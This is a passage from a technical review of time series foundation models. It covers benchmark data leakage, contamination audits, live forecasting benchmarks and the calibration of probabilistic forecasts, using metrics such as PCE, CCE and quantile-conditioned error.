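| Mean absolute error up to 1 May 2020 | 217 | 190 |
| Mean absolute error afterwards | 108.3 | 108.7 |

During the crash, the model with leakage did better in eight of the ten runs, by up to 37%. A paired t-test on the ten published pairs gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the difference is probably not due to the random seeds. The difference disappeared after 1 May, which also fits leakage better than a general benefit from more recent data. But one of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, whose 30 companies are nearly all in the S&P 500, so one of the "correlated" series was nearly a copy of the test series. The two versions also differed in more than the crash, because the authors chose the second version's settings, such as its number of layers, using index data from late 2020.

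Small models suit this kind of research because researchers can train them twice on data that differ in one respect, which would be very expensive with a large model. The two experiments therefore show that indirect leakage can happen, and that about 1,600 leaked observations among 205,000 can be enough, but they cannot show how large the effect is in a TSFM. Meyer and colleagues expect large models to be more susceptible, because they can retain more detail and their training data probably contain more series related to any given test. The Moirai results also suggest this, although they concern direct leakage. However, the effect could be weaker in large models. Seven indices are 1.4% of 484 series, a far larger share than they would be among millions, and a large model that receives only past values, without dates, would have to recognise early 2020 from the context window alone. Meyer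 and colleagues conclude that the size of the effect in real TSFMs is still largely unknown.

A related dispute is whether a model may be tested on a series it was trained on at a different sampling frequency. The TiRex, TimesFM and fev-bench papers allow this because they treat hourly and daily versions of a series as practically independent. Meyer and colleagues count it as indirect leakage because both versions contain the same trends and seasonal patterns. Their view seems right for slow events, since a month-long heat wave is as visible in daily demand as in hourly demand.

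### Auditing a released model

Documentation shows only the leakage that developers know about and report. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, try to detect direct leakage from a model's behaviour instead. A low error proves little, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has never trained on it. Their method therefore measures how the model changes with further training. It fine-tunes the model on the suspect dataset for ten passes and records the loss $\ell_t$ and the weights $\theta_t$ after each pass $t$. The *adaptation efficiency* is the relative fall in the loss divided by the distance the weights have moved:

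$$a_t = \frac{(\ell_0 - \ell_t)/\ell_0}{\lVert \theta_t - \theta_0 \rVert}.$$

If the model was already trained on the data, further training on it should lower the loss quickly while hardly changing the weights. An easy dataset can produce the same pattern, so the method runs four reference models through the same procedure. None of them was pretrained on time series, and one, VisionTS, was pretrained on photographs. A logistic regression converts the differences and ratios between the tested model's results and those of the references into a probability of contamination. The threshold for calling a dataset contaminated is the highest probability assigned to any calibration dataset with no documented contamination. This keeps false positives rare but misses more real contamination.

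Li and colleagues tested the method on six models and 137 datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for contaminated and clean datasets, was 0.603, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The correlation between its verdicts and the labels was 0.125 when calculated for each model and then averaged, and 0.498 when calculated over all models together. The lower figure is the relevant one because a method can do well on the pooled data by telling models apart rather than datasets. According to the labels, Moirai 1 trained on 132 of the 137 datasets and Chronos on only 19. A rule that called every dataset contaminated for Kairos and the two Moirai versions, and clean for the other three models, would reach a pooled correlation of 0.77 on the full list without examining any data.

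The labels are also uncertain, since "clean" only means that no official document mentions the dataset. As a further control, Li and colleagues used the 50 datasets of the TIME benchmark, which *It's TIME* presents as free of leakage. The method wrongly flagged eight of 300 combinations of model and dataset. False alarms were therefore rare, but this control doesn't test whether the method can detect leakage, and a method that never flagged anything would have scored better. At this level of accuracy, a positive result is a reason to investigate, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the data were new to the model.

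### Two requirements and what they cost

Since neither documents nor audits can establish whether a model has seen the test data, Meyer and colleagues want benchmarks to rule out leakage by design. They require the test data to be novel, which leaves developers free to train on anything they can find. They also require the test period to begin after the latest date in the training data of any model compared.

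The second requirement would be enough on its own to rule out both kinds of leakage, since no training collection can contain values from after its end date. Novel data are still a useful safeguard, because developers often do not publish the date their training data end. However, a dataset that is only new to benchmarks does not stay novel for long. TIME's data, for example, have been public since February 2026, so anyone training a model now can include them.

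Test data must come from after a model's training cutoff, or after its release if the cutoff is unknown, so each new model in a comparison can make older test data unusable for all of them. One solution is to collect forecasts continuously. *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform from Meyer's group at Paderborn University, runs 14 forecasting challenges on electricity load, generation and prices. Models must submit their forecasts before the next measurement arrives, within 15 minutes or an hour depending on the data. The platform compares two models only on rounds in which both took part. Continuous collection requires permanent infrastructure, including a database that records what was known at each moment, because grid operators later correct their figures. So far the platform scores only point forecasts. Its confidence intervals come from replaying the same rounds in random order, so they do not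 show how much a rating depends on the particular days covered.

A recent test period also gives a small sample. Suppose a grid operator tests a model on the 90 days since its release, with one forecast of peak demand per day. If demand exceeds the forecast 0.9 quantile on 10% of days in the long run, and the days are independent, the observed share will usually lie between about 4% and 16%. The operator could not reliably tell a well-calibrated model from one with a true rate of 15%. The test period would also contain only about one event of the kind that happens on one day in a hundred.

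A long-running public series can supply recent test data and a long context window, but its earlier values are probably in the training data of many models. A new source, such as a newly installed sensor, avoids this problem but gives a model little history to work from. Private data are often a better compromise. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) uses an unpublished electricity consumption dataset, and *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Aziz Ezzat, 2026) uses two datasets to limit the risk of contamination. But others cannot repeat a test on private data, and indirect leakage remains possible if the data are old.

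### Results on later data

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compares 13 forecasting methods on data from 1 January 2026 onwards: six pretrained models, three models trained on each dataset, and four classical methods. The table shows the MASE of two of the pretrained models, both from 2025.

| Data | Series | Test period | Seasonal naive | Best classical method | TimesFM-2.5 | Chronos-2 |
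|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 14 days | 1.080 | 0.928 | 0.695 | 0.734 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | 1.642 | 1.499 | 1.089 | 1.106 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 8 months | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | 1.359 | 1.191 | 1.073 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | 1.142 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
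| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | 1.443 | 1.045 | 1.201 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | 2.405 | 2.405 | 2.400 | 2.390 |

The pretrained models clearly beat the classical methods in the first five groups. For exchange rates, the study found no significant difference between any of the 13 methods, including the seasonal naive forecast. This is unsurprising, because economists have struggled for four decades to beat a forecast of no change. For electricity, the best method was Theta, which combines a trend line with a smoothed average of recent values. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi count this as a loss for the pretrained models, but they found no significant difference there either.

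The test periods are very short, with one forecast per series starting on 1 January. The electricity results therefore cover only New Year's Day and the day after. Demand on a public holiday is unusual, and all 46 series come from one small country's grid, so the results are too narrow to show a grid operator that Theta is better for electricity, or even as good. For air quality, N-BEATS, a neural network trained on the dataset itself, had the same MASE as TimesFM-2.5, so pretraining can add little when an organisation has enough data to train its own model.

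The study also includes TimesFM-3, which it says came out before 2026. But Google released the model on 31 August 2026, so its training data could include most of the test period. Leakage may therefore have affected its results, although they are close to those of TimesFM-2.5.

The largest gains are on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the original TimesFM's training data. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that familiarity with this kind of data explains part of the gain. To check, they compared the TimesFM and Chronos models on identical series, so that the difficulty of the series could not explain the difference. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on Wikipedia data but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pattern appears in just one field and the design of TimesFM might simply suit page views. If the explanation is right,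 testing on a later period removes leakage but still favours models on the kinds of data they trained on. That advantage would help someone forecasting page views but not a hospital whose data look like nothing in the training collection.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a live benchmark with 17 datasets from fields such as weather, rivers, finance and news. The published results cover the ten datasets that had reliable data in June 2026. The table gives average ranks among 12 methods, by CRPS and by root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures point accuracy.

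| Method | Average rank by RMSE | Average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Toto 1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

This CRPS ranking nearly reverses the order on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, where Chronos-2 leads these models. Wen and colleagues conclude that the leaders on fixed benchmarks cope badly with changing conditions, but the rest of the evidence makes this doubtful. In the paper's weekly CRPS rankings from the end of June to late July, the lead alternates among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. A technical cause seems more likely than changing conditions, which would have had to move models from the bottom to the top within weeks. The benchmark's software treats a point forecast as a distribution with no spread. If it failed to read a model's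 quantiles, that model would get a good RMSE rank and a poor CRPS rank, as TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 did.

Another live benchmark, *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026), also contradicts the reversal. It uses forecasts of activity on 400 popular GitHub software projects. Up to 12 February 2026, TimesFM-2.5 had the best average CRPS rank (2.0) of 11 methods, and the four pretrained models took the first four places. The hourly forecasts started only on 8 February, so they cover a few days at most.

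*TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) uses 73 datasets from new sources instead of data from a later period. It reports that no open model had trained on them. Unlike most benchmarks, it also tunes the settings of the older methods for each task. On forecasts of single series without covariates, the 21 highest-ranked models were all pretrained. By MASE, TiRex won 75% of its comparisons, TimesFM-2.5 73%, ARIMA 42% and the seasonal naive forecast 30%. Some of the lower results look wrong. Theta won only 22%, less than the seasonal naive forecast, although it beat that forecast on six of the seven groups of 2026 data. Sundial won 3%, yet it ranked third by CRPS in LiveHouse-TS.

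Each of these tests has faults, but in all of them pretrained models beat simple methods on most of the data that were new in at least one sense. Leakage therefore cannot explain their whole advantage on public benchmarks. The share it does explain is unknown and probably differs between models, because their training data overlap with the benchmarks to very different degrees.

An organisation choosing a model can check for leakage more easily than the maintainers of a public benchmark can, because it only has to consider the training cutoffs of a few models. It can backtest each model on the organisation's own data from before and after the model's release, and compare the model's lead over a locally fitted method in the two periods. If both periods cover the same seasons and the lead is much smaller after the release, the older results probably benefited from leakage. The organisation can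 still keep the older period in the test because it includes heat waves and epidemics, and use the change in the lead to estimate roughly how far to discount the scores.

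## Calibration as distinct from accuracy and sharpness

An organisation that backtests models on its own data still has to choose its metrics. A grid operator, for example, cannot tell from MASE or WQL whether demand exceeds the forecast 0.9 quantile in 10% of hours or in 25%.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, outcomes fall below its 0.9 quantile nine times in ten and below its median half the time. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. Measuring sharpness requires only the forecasts, while measuring calibration also requires the outcomes.

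Calibration by itself is easy to achieve. A forecaster who issues the historical distribution every day is calibrated as long as conditions stay stable, but gives no warning of an unusual day. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) therefore proposes maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the narrowest of the calibrated forecasts. The calibration condition is necessary because any model can become sharper by understating its uncertainty.

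Coverage alone is weak evidence of forecast quality, as their wind speed data show. They compared 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts for a wind farm in the north-western United States. The 90% intervals covered 89.2% of outcomes for a method that adds its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed, and 88.4% for an elaborate method based on meteorological expertise.

### Four forecasts of one quantity

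Let the outcome be $Y = X + e$, where $X$ and $e$ are independent standard normal variables. $X$ stands for what a forecaster can know in advance, such as tomorrow's weather, and $e$ for what nobody can predict. The ideal forecast is a normal distribution centred on $X$ with standard deviation 1. The table compares this forecast with one that ignores $X$ and two that use $X$ but have the wrong spread.

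| Forecast | Mean absolute error of the median | Width of 80% interval | Outcomes in 80% interval | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on $X$, standard deviation 1 (ideal) | 0.80 | 2.56 | 80% | 0.56 |
| Centred on 0, variance 2 (ignores $X$) | 1.13 | 3.62 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Centred on $X$, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 48% | 0.61 |
| Centred on $X$, standard deviation 2 | 0.80 | 5.13 | 99% | 0.66 |

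The CRPS values follow from a formula that Gneiting and colleagues give for any predictive distribution $F$. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are two independent draws from $F$, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|Z - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|Z - Z'|.$$

A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ has an average absolute value of about $0.798s$. For the forecast with standard deviation 0.5, $Z - Y$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{1.25}$, so the first term averages 0.892. $Z - Z'$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{0.5}$, so the second term is 0.282, and the difference is 0.61.

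This forecast scores much better than the one that ignores $X$, even though its 80% interval misses more than half of the outcomes. To see why, let $G$ be the actual distribution of the outcomes that follow whenever a model issues the forecast $F$. Averaging the CRPS over those outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{CRPS}] = \int \big(F(z) - G(z)\big)^2 dz + \int G(z)\big(1 - G(z)\big)\, dz.$$

The first integral penalizes miscalibration and is zero when the stated probabilities are right. The second measures how much the outcomes still vary once the forecast is known. If the forecast is calibrated, $G$ equals $F$, so the second integral depends only on the forecast's sharpness. The forecast that ignores $X$ scores 0 + 0.80, the narrow one 0.05 + 0.56, and the wide one 0.09 + 0.56.

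CRPS therefore rewards both properties, but better information can offset poor calibration. WQL works the same way, because the true quantile minimises the expected pinball loss at each level. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes this as a general feature of proper scores, which a forecaster optimises by reporting the true distribution.

The trade-off is often reasonable for choosing a model. Doubling the spread of the narrow forecast would make it ideal, while no adjustment could add the missing information to the forecast that ignores $X$. But an operator who held only enough generation to meet the narrow forecast's 0.9 quantile would run short in 26% of hours instead of the planned 10%. CRPS also penalises forecasts that are too narrow less than forecasts that are too wide. In this example, halving the true spread raises CRPS by 0.046, and doubling it raises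 CRPS by twice as much.

### Measuring calibration alone

The *probability integral transform* (PIT) of an outcome is $F(y)$, the probability the forecast gave to values up to and including $y$. An outcome at the predicted 0.3 quantile has a PIT of 0.3. If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram usually means the distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the extremes. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are too high or too low. The lowest and highest tenths of the histogram would each contain 26% of outcomes for the narrow forecast in the example, and about 0.5% for the wide one.

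A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good, since the forecast that ignores $X$ also has one. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill invented a forecaster whose histogram is almost flat even though it picks at random among three faulty forecasts: one centred half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one with a standard deviation of 1.3. The errors cancel, and the cumulative share of PIT values never differs from that of a uniform distribution by more than 0.0032. Only measures that examine groups of forecasts separately can detect such cancellation.

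The *probabilistic calibration error* (PCE) reduces the comparison to one number. For $N$ outcomes $y_i$ with predicted quantiles $q_{i,\tau}$ at levels $\tau$ in a set $Q$,

$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\tau \in Q}\left|\,\tau - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{y_i \le q_{i,\tau}\}\right|.$$

With the usual nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, PCE ranges from 0 to 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when all outcomes lie above every predicted quantile, or all lie below every one. The narrow forecast has a PCE of 0.10 and the wide one 0.11. Adler and colleagues suggest, as a loose guide, that values below 0.05 are much better than values above 0.15. Small samples inflate PCE because chance deviations count as errors. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 90 independent outcomes would have an average PCE of about 0.035.

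PCE does not show whether intervals are too narrow or too wide. The *centred calibration error* (CCE) does, by comparing the nominal coverage $s$ of several central intervals with their actual coverage:

$$\text{CCE} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(s - \text{share of outcomes inside the } s\text{-interval}\big), \qquad S = \{0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8\}.$$

A positive CCE means the intervals contain too few outcomes, so the model is overconfident, and a negative CCE means it is underconfident. The narrow forecast has a CCE of +0.22 and the wide one −0.25. When correctly centred intervals are too narrow at every level, or too wide at every level, the absolute value of the CCE is 2.25 times the PCE. A much smaller ratio means something else is causing the miscalibration.

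### Five foundation models on six datasets

Adler and colleagues (ICLR 2026) applied these measures to Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. For comparison, they fitted an ARIMA model to each series and trained N-BEATS on each dataset. Every method forecast 64 steps ahead, and the starting point then moved forward by one, four or eight steps until the series ended. In the table, relative width is the average width of the prediction intervals divided by the distance between the same quantiles of the observed data.

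| Dataset | Series | PCE, five TSFMs | PCE, N-BEATS | PCE, ARIMA | CCE, five TSFMs | Relative width, five TSFMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 239 | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.18 to 0.25 |
| Shop sales (M5), daily | 70 | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.23 to 0.26 |
| Glucose, every 5 minutes | 16 | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 | −0.05 to 0.03 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
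| Heart rate, every second | 6 | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 | −0.06 to 0.11 | 0.50 to 0.72 |
| New York crime reports, daily | 5 | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 | −0.04 to 0.02 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| US patent filings, monthly | 83 | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

On five of the six datasets, the pretrained models had a PCE near or below 0.05, and no model was clearly the best. They were also not generally overconfident, unlike many image classifiers and language models. Adler and colleagues think this is because TSFMs train on quantile loss, which penalises wrong probabilities directly. But CCE is a signed average, so a value near zero can also mean that a model is overconfident on some series and underconfident on others.

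Training on a dataset did not visibly improve calibration on it. Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had both trained on the M5 sales data, yet they had the highest PCE of the five TSFMs there.

On glucose, the models were well calibrated but not very sharp. Most of their intervals were about as wide as the usual range of readings, so, averaged over the 64 steps (more than five hours), they resembled the forecast that ignores $X$. A clinician could trust the probabilities but would learn little from them about the next few hours.

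The patent forecasts, which extend more than five years ahead, were poor in every respect, and their medians missed by a wide margin. Adler and colleagues describe all the models as overconfident there, but for most of the TSFMs, narrow intervals explain only a small part of the calibration error. Moirai 2.0, for example, had a PCE of 0.154 and a CCE of 0.046. With that PCE, its CCE would have been about 0.35 if its intervals had simply been too narrow. Its forecasts must often have been too high or too low, or its intervals too narrow for some series and too wide for others.

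On the glucose data, ARIMA had the lowest WQL (56.3, compared with 56.6 for TiRex) but the worst calibration of all seven methods. Its 50% intervals contained 78% of outcomes on average. ARIMA's lead in WQL was only half a percent, so the metric did not strongly favour the worse-calibrated model, but it also did not reflect a large difference in calibration. On the crime data, N-BEATS had the lowest WQL, although its PCE was about three times that of the worst-calibrated TSFM. Adler and colleagues found that WQL often correlates with MASE across the series within a dataset, while PCE does not.

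However, the comparison with ARIMA is probably unfair. As a control, Adler and colleagues generated one series of pure random noise and one with a simple linear dependence, on which ARIMA can in principle be perfect. ARIMA's medians were the most accurate on both, but its intervals were about twice as wide as those of the TSFMs. Its CCE was −0.24 on both series, almost the same as for the worked forecast with double the correct spread. ARIMA estimates its spread from its own errors, so such a large discrepancy on ideal data suggests a mistake in converting its output into quantiles. If so, the study overstates the TSFMs' advantage over ARIMA, but its results for the TSFMs themselves are unaffected.

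Those results hold for a limited range of conditions. The study covers quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, so it cannot show how the models handle extremes. The models forecast each series only from its own past. The health data are small, with glucose readings from 16 people over about ten days and heart rates from six recordings of volunteers who were meditating. None of these data come from hospital patients under treatment. The 1,800 heart-rate forecasts overlap heavily, so they contain much less independent information than 1,800 separate forecasts would. Adler and colleagues did not test what happens to calibration when conditions change, and they leave this for future work.

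The TSFMs again had lower calibration errors than the two baselines on part of GIFT-Eval. This adds little evidence about their calibration on new series, because developers train on much of that benchmark's data.

### The effect of the output head

The models in this comparison all predict quantiles directly. To find out whether the form of the output matters, Adler and colleagues kept each model's main network fixed and trained four new output heads on the same separate dataset: quantile, Gaussian, Student-t and a mixture of different distributions. The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads were about equally well calibrated, while the Gaussian heads were consistently underconfident.

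Heavy-tailed data would produce this result. A single normal curve must widen to fit rare large errors, which makes its central intervals too wide. For example, if outcomes follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the 80% interval of the best-fitting normal distribution covers 89% of them. In a further test, mixtures of five Gaussians did about as well as the other flexible heads, which supports this explanation. The switch from densities to quantiles in Toto 2.0 and Moirai 2.0 therefore probably did not harm calibration between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles.

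Models differ from one another more than these heads do. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measured PCE on 55 short-horizon GIFT-Eval tasks, pooling all forecast steps.

| Model | Output | Average PCE |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1 (three sizes) | parametric density | 0.048 to 0.054 |
| TiRex | quantiles | 0.050 |
| Chronos-Bolt (two sizes) | quantiles | 0.051 to 0.052 |
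| TabPFN-TS | bins | 0.063 |
| Chronos-2 | quantiles | 0.064 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | quantiles | 0.074 |
| Chronos-T5 (two sizes) | bins | 0.102 to 0.104 |
| Sundial | sampled trajectories | 0.147 |

Sundial's 80% interval covered only 40% of outcomes. Sampling 500 paths instead of 100 barely changed its error, so the small number of paths does not explain the poor coverage. Adler and colleagues tested neither Sundial nor Chronos-T5, so their favourable conclusion applies to a group of quantile models rather than to TSFMs in general. The calibration ranking also differs from GIFT-Eval's accuracy ranking, with Chronos-2 less well calibrated than its predecessor, Chronos-Bolt.

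### Overconfidence in long forecasts

Calibration gets worse when a model feeds its own forecasts back as input. Adler and colleagues tested 256-step forecasts on the four datasets with enough data and varied how many steps Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0 and Moirai 2.0 produced per pass. All the autoregressive forecasts were overconfident, and more so when each pass was short. With branching and passes of 16 or 32 steps, the CCE often exceeded 0.15, so intervals that should have contained half of the outcomes on average contained less than 35%. Random trajectories reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the whole period without feeding anything back, tended to be better calibrated and required much less computation.

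Both methods lose some uncertainty on each pass, so using shorter passes repeats the loss more often. Branching carries forward only the values between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, which cuts off the tails of the distribution. The trajectory method draws each step independently. If demand stays high all day, the real path remains above the median for hours, while an independently drawn path jumps above and below it. The next pass then starts from a history that looks more typical than the real one would.

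### Six models at longer horizons

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion. The study tested Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2.0, Sundial, TimesFM and Toto on three series: per-second vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction over about two hours, hourly load on the Polish power grid over 17 months, and daily prices of a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

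The *interval coverage error* (ICE) is the absolute difference between the share of outcomes outside the 80% interval and the expected 20%. Intervals that are too wide can produce an ICE of at most 0.2, so any higher value means the model is overconfident. The *interval mean absolute error* is the average distance by which outcomes miss the interval, counting those inside as zero. It distinguishes a model that often misses narrowly from one that misses by a lot.

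On traffic data, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated 10 seconds ahead but very overconfident 1,800 seconds ahead. The table shows the results at 1,800 seconds and how each model produces long forecasts.

| Model | Method for long forecasts | ICE | Outcomes in 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | feeds back one value per step (version 2.0) | 0.73 | 7% |
| Moirai 2.0 | branching | 0.56 | 24% |
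| Toto 1.0 | random trajectories | 0.07 | 73% or 87% |
| Chronos-2 | 1,024 steps at once, then branching | below 0.06 | 74% to 86% |
| TiRex | no feedback | below 0.06 | 74% to 86% |

The order in the table is what we would expect from Adler and colleagues' experiments on long forecasts. Their main test found TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 about as well calibrated as TiRex, but it stopped at 64 steps. Michael and colleagues attribute Moirai's narrow intervals on long Polish load forecasts to autoregression. The comparison is less certain for TimesFM, because Michael and colleagues tested a version with 200 million parameters, while Adler and colleagues studied TimesFM-2.0, which has 500 million and may extend its forecasts differently.

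Michael and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to architecture, contrasting TiRex's recurrent network and Chronos-2 with patch-based transformers. They credit Toto's good result to its Student-t mixture head, but the head experiment makes that unlikely, because Student-t and quantile heads were equally well calibrated on the same network. They also say Chronos-2 converts values into a fixed vocabulary, which is how Chronos-T5 works. Chronos-2 predicts quantiles directly, as Moirai 2.0 does, so the number of passes better explains the gap between the two models.

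The size of the collapse on traffic is very uncertain. Each test window needs 900 seconds of history plus twice the forecast horizon, so at the longest horizon the series of 7,478 observations has room for only two windows, both from the same two hours at one junction. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested 14 models on 21 datasets. Their average PCE rose from 0.056 for forecasts of about 49 steps to 0.085 for 491 steps and 0.097 for 737 steps. Calibration clearly worsens as forecasts get longer, but typically by much less than in the traffic data.

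The two studies agree about Sundial. On Polish load, its ICE was about 0.45, so its 80% interval covered roughly 35% of outcomes. TiRex's ICE stayed between 0.01 and 0.04 in every test on the same series. Chronos-2's ICE fell from 0.17 to 0.04 as its context window grew from 120 to 624 hours, so a grid operator who gives it only five days of data may get much less reliable intervals than published results suggest.

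Michael and colleagues' results do not support the fundamental trade-off they report between accuracy and calibration. Chronos-2 had the most stable accuracy on long traffic forecasts and was among the most accurate on long load forecasts, and with enough history it was well calibrated on both. TiRex had the lowest reported error for share prices a year ahead and some of the most reliable intervals. An organisation can therefore look for a model that is both accurate and well calibrated, provided it tests coverage at the horizon and with the amount of history it will use.

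## Calibration at each forecast step and at each predicted value

The calibration errors in the previous section pool all forecasts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand at 03:00 and 18:00 each day. Demand falls below the predicted 0.9 quantile on 98% of days at 03:00 and on 82% of days at 18:00. The pooled share is 90%, so the forecasts look calibrated at this level, even though each forecast step is off by 8 percentage points. An operator who scheduled only enough supply to meet that quantile would run short on 18% of evenings.

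Errors can also cancel within a single step. In the earlier example, the outcome was $Y = X + e$, where $X$ is what a forecaster can know in advance. A forecaster who overreacts to $X$ might issue a normal distribution centred on $1.5X$ with variance 1.25. The outcome differs from that centre by $e - 0.5X$, which also has variance 1.25, so across all values of $X$, outcomes fall below every predicted quantile as often as they should and the PIT histogram is flat. But the forecasts are too high when $X$ is positive and too low when it is negative. Outcomes exceed the 0.9 quantile only 1.5% of the time when $X$ is 1.5, and 25% of the time when $X$ is −1.5.

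### Pooled, step-wise and quantile-conditioned error

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* defines a series of increasingly strict errors that expose both kinds of cancellation. Let $c_h(\tau)$ be the share of outcomes at step $h$ that do not exceed the predicted $\tau$-quantile. The *pooled error* is the PCE of the previous section, which averages these shares over all $H$ steps before comparing them with $\tau$. The *step-wise error* makes the comparison at each step and then averages:

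$$\text{PCE}_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\tau \in Q}\left|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(\tau) - \tau\right|, \qquad \text{PCE}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,H}\sum_{\tau \in Q}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big|c_h(\tau) - \tau\big|.$$

The *quantile-conditioned error* (QCE) compares only forecasts with the same predicted value. If a model puts the 0.9 quantile of 18:00 demand at 1,150 megawatts on many evenings, demand should stay within 1,150 megawatts on 90% of those evenings. With $c_h(\tau \mid q)$ as the share among forecasts whose $\tau$-quantile equals $q$, and an average $\mathbb{E}_q$ over the values that the model predicts,

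$$\text{QCE}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,H}\sum_{\tau \in Q}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_q\big|c_h(\tau \mid q) - \tau\big|.$$

PCE-max and QCE-max use the worst step instead of the average over steps. The errors always have the same order:

$$\text{PCE}_{\text{pool}} \le \text{PCE}_{\text{avg}} \le \text{QCE}_{\text{avg}} \le \text{QCE}_{\text{max}}.$$

The first inequality holds because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. For example, errors of +8 and −8 points average to 0, but their absolute values average to 8. The second holds for the same reason, since the coverage at one step is an average of the coverages at different predicted values. The third holds because an average over steps cannot exceed the largest value at any step.

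The *horizon gap*, PCE-avg minus PCE-pool, measures how much error cancels across forecast steps. The *conditioning gap*, QCE-avg minus PCE-avg, measures how much cancels across predicted values. For the operator's two hours, the horizon gap is 0.08 at the 0.9 level. The overreacting forecaster has a PCE of zero and a QCE of about 0.11 over the usual nine levels, so its conditioning gap is also about 0.11.

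The gaps only capture errors that change sign, so a model with a gap of zero can still be more reliable in some places than in others. If the operator's two shares were 88% and 72%, the pooled and step-wise errors would both be 10 points and the gap would be zero, although the hours would still differ by 16 points.

The idea of conditioning on the predicted quantile comes from weather forecasting. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, place it in a general theory and prove that, for continuous distributions, quantile-conditioned calibration implies average calibration. They give counterexamples to the converse, but prove that the two are equivalent at a given quantile level if the forecast's error is independent of the predicted quantile. A conditioning gap can therefore arise only when the error depends on the predicted quantile, as in the overreacting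 forecast, where the error contains $-0.5X$.

Auto-calibration is a strict condition. It requires that, across all cases where a model issued the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is hard to check directly because a TSFM almost never issues the same distribution twice. A workable compromise is to condition on the predicted value of one quantile at a time.

### Results for 14 models

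The November 2026 study computed these errors for each of its 770 combinations of model and GIFT-Eval task. The step-wise error exceeded the pooled error in 98% of them and was 40% higher on average. QCE-avg was about a third higher than the step-wise error. The table shows four of the models, and its last column gives the conditioning gap minus the part expected from chance.

| Model | PCE-pool | PCE-avg | PCE-max | QCE-avg | QCE-max | Corrected conditioning gap |
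|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.017 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.188 | 0.012 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.171 | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.263 | 0.009 |

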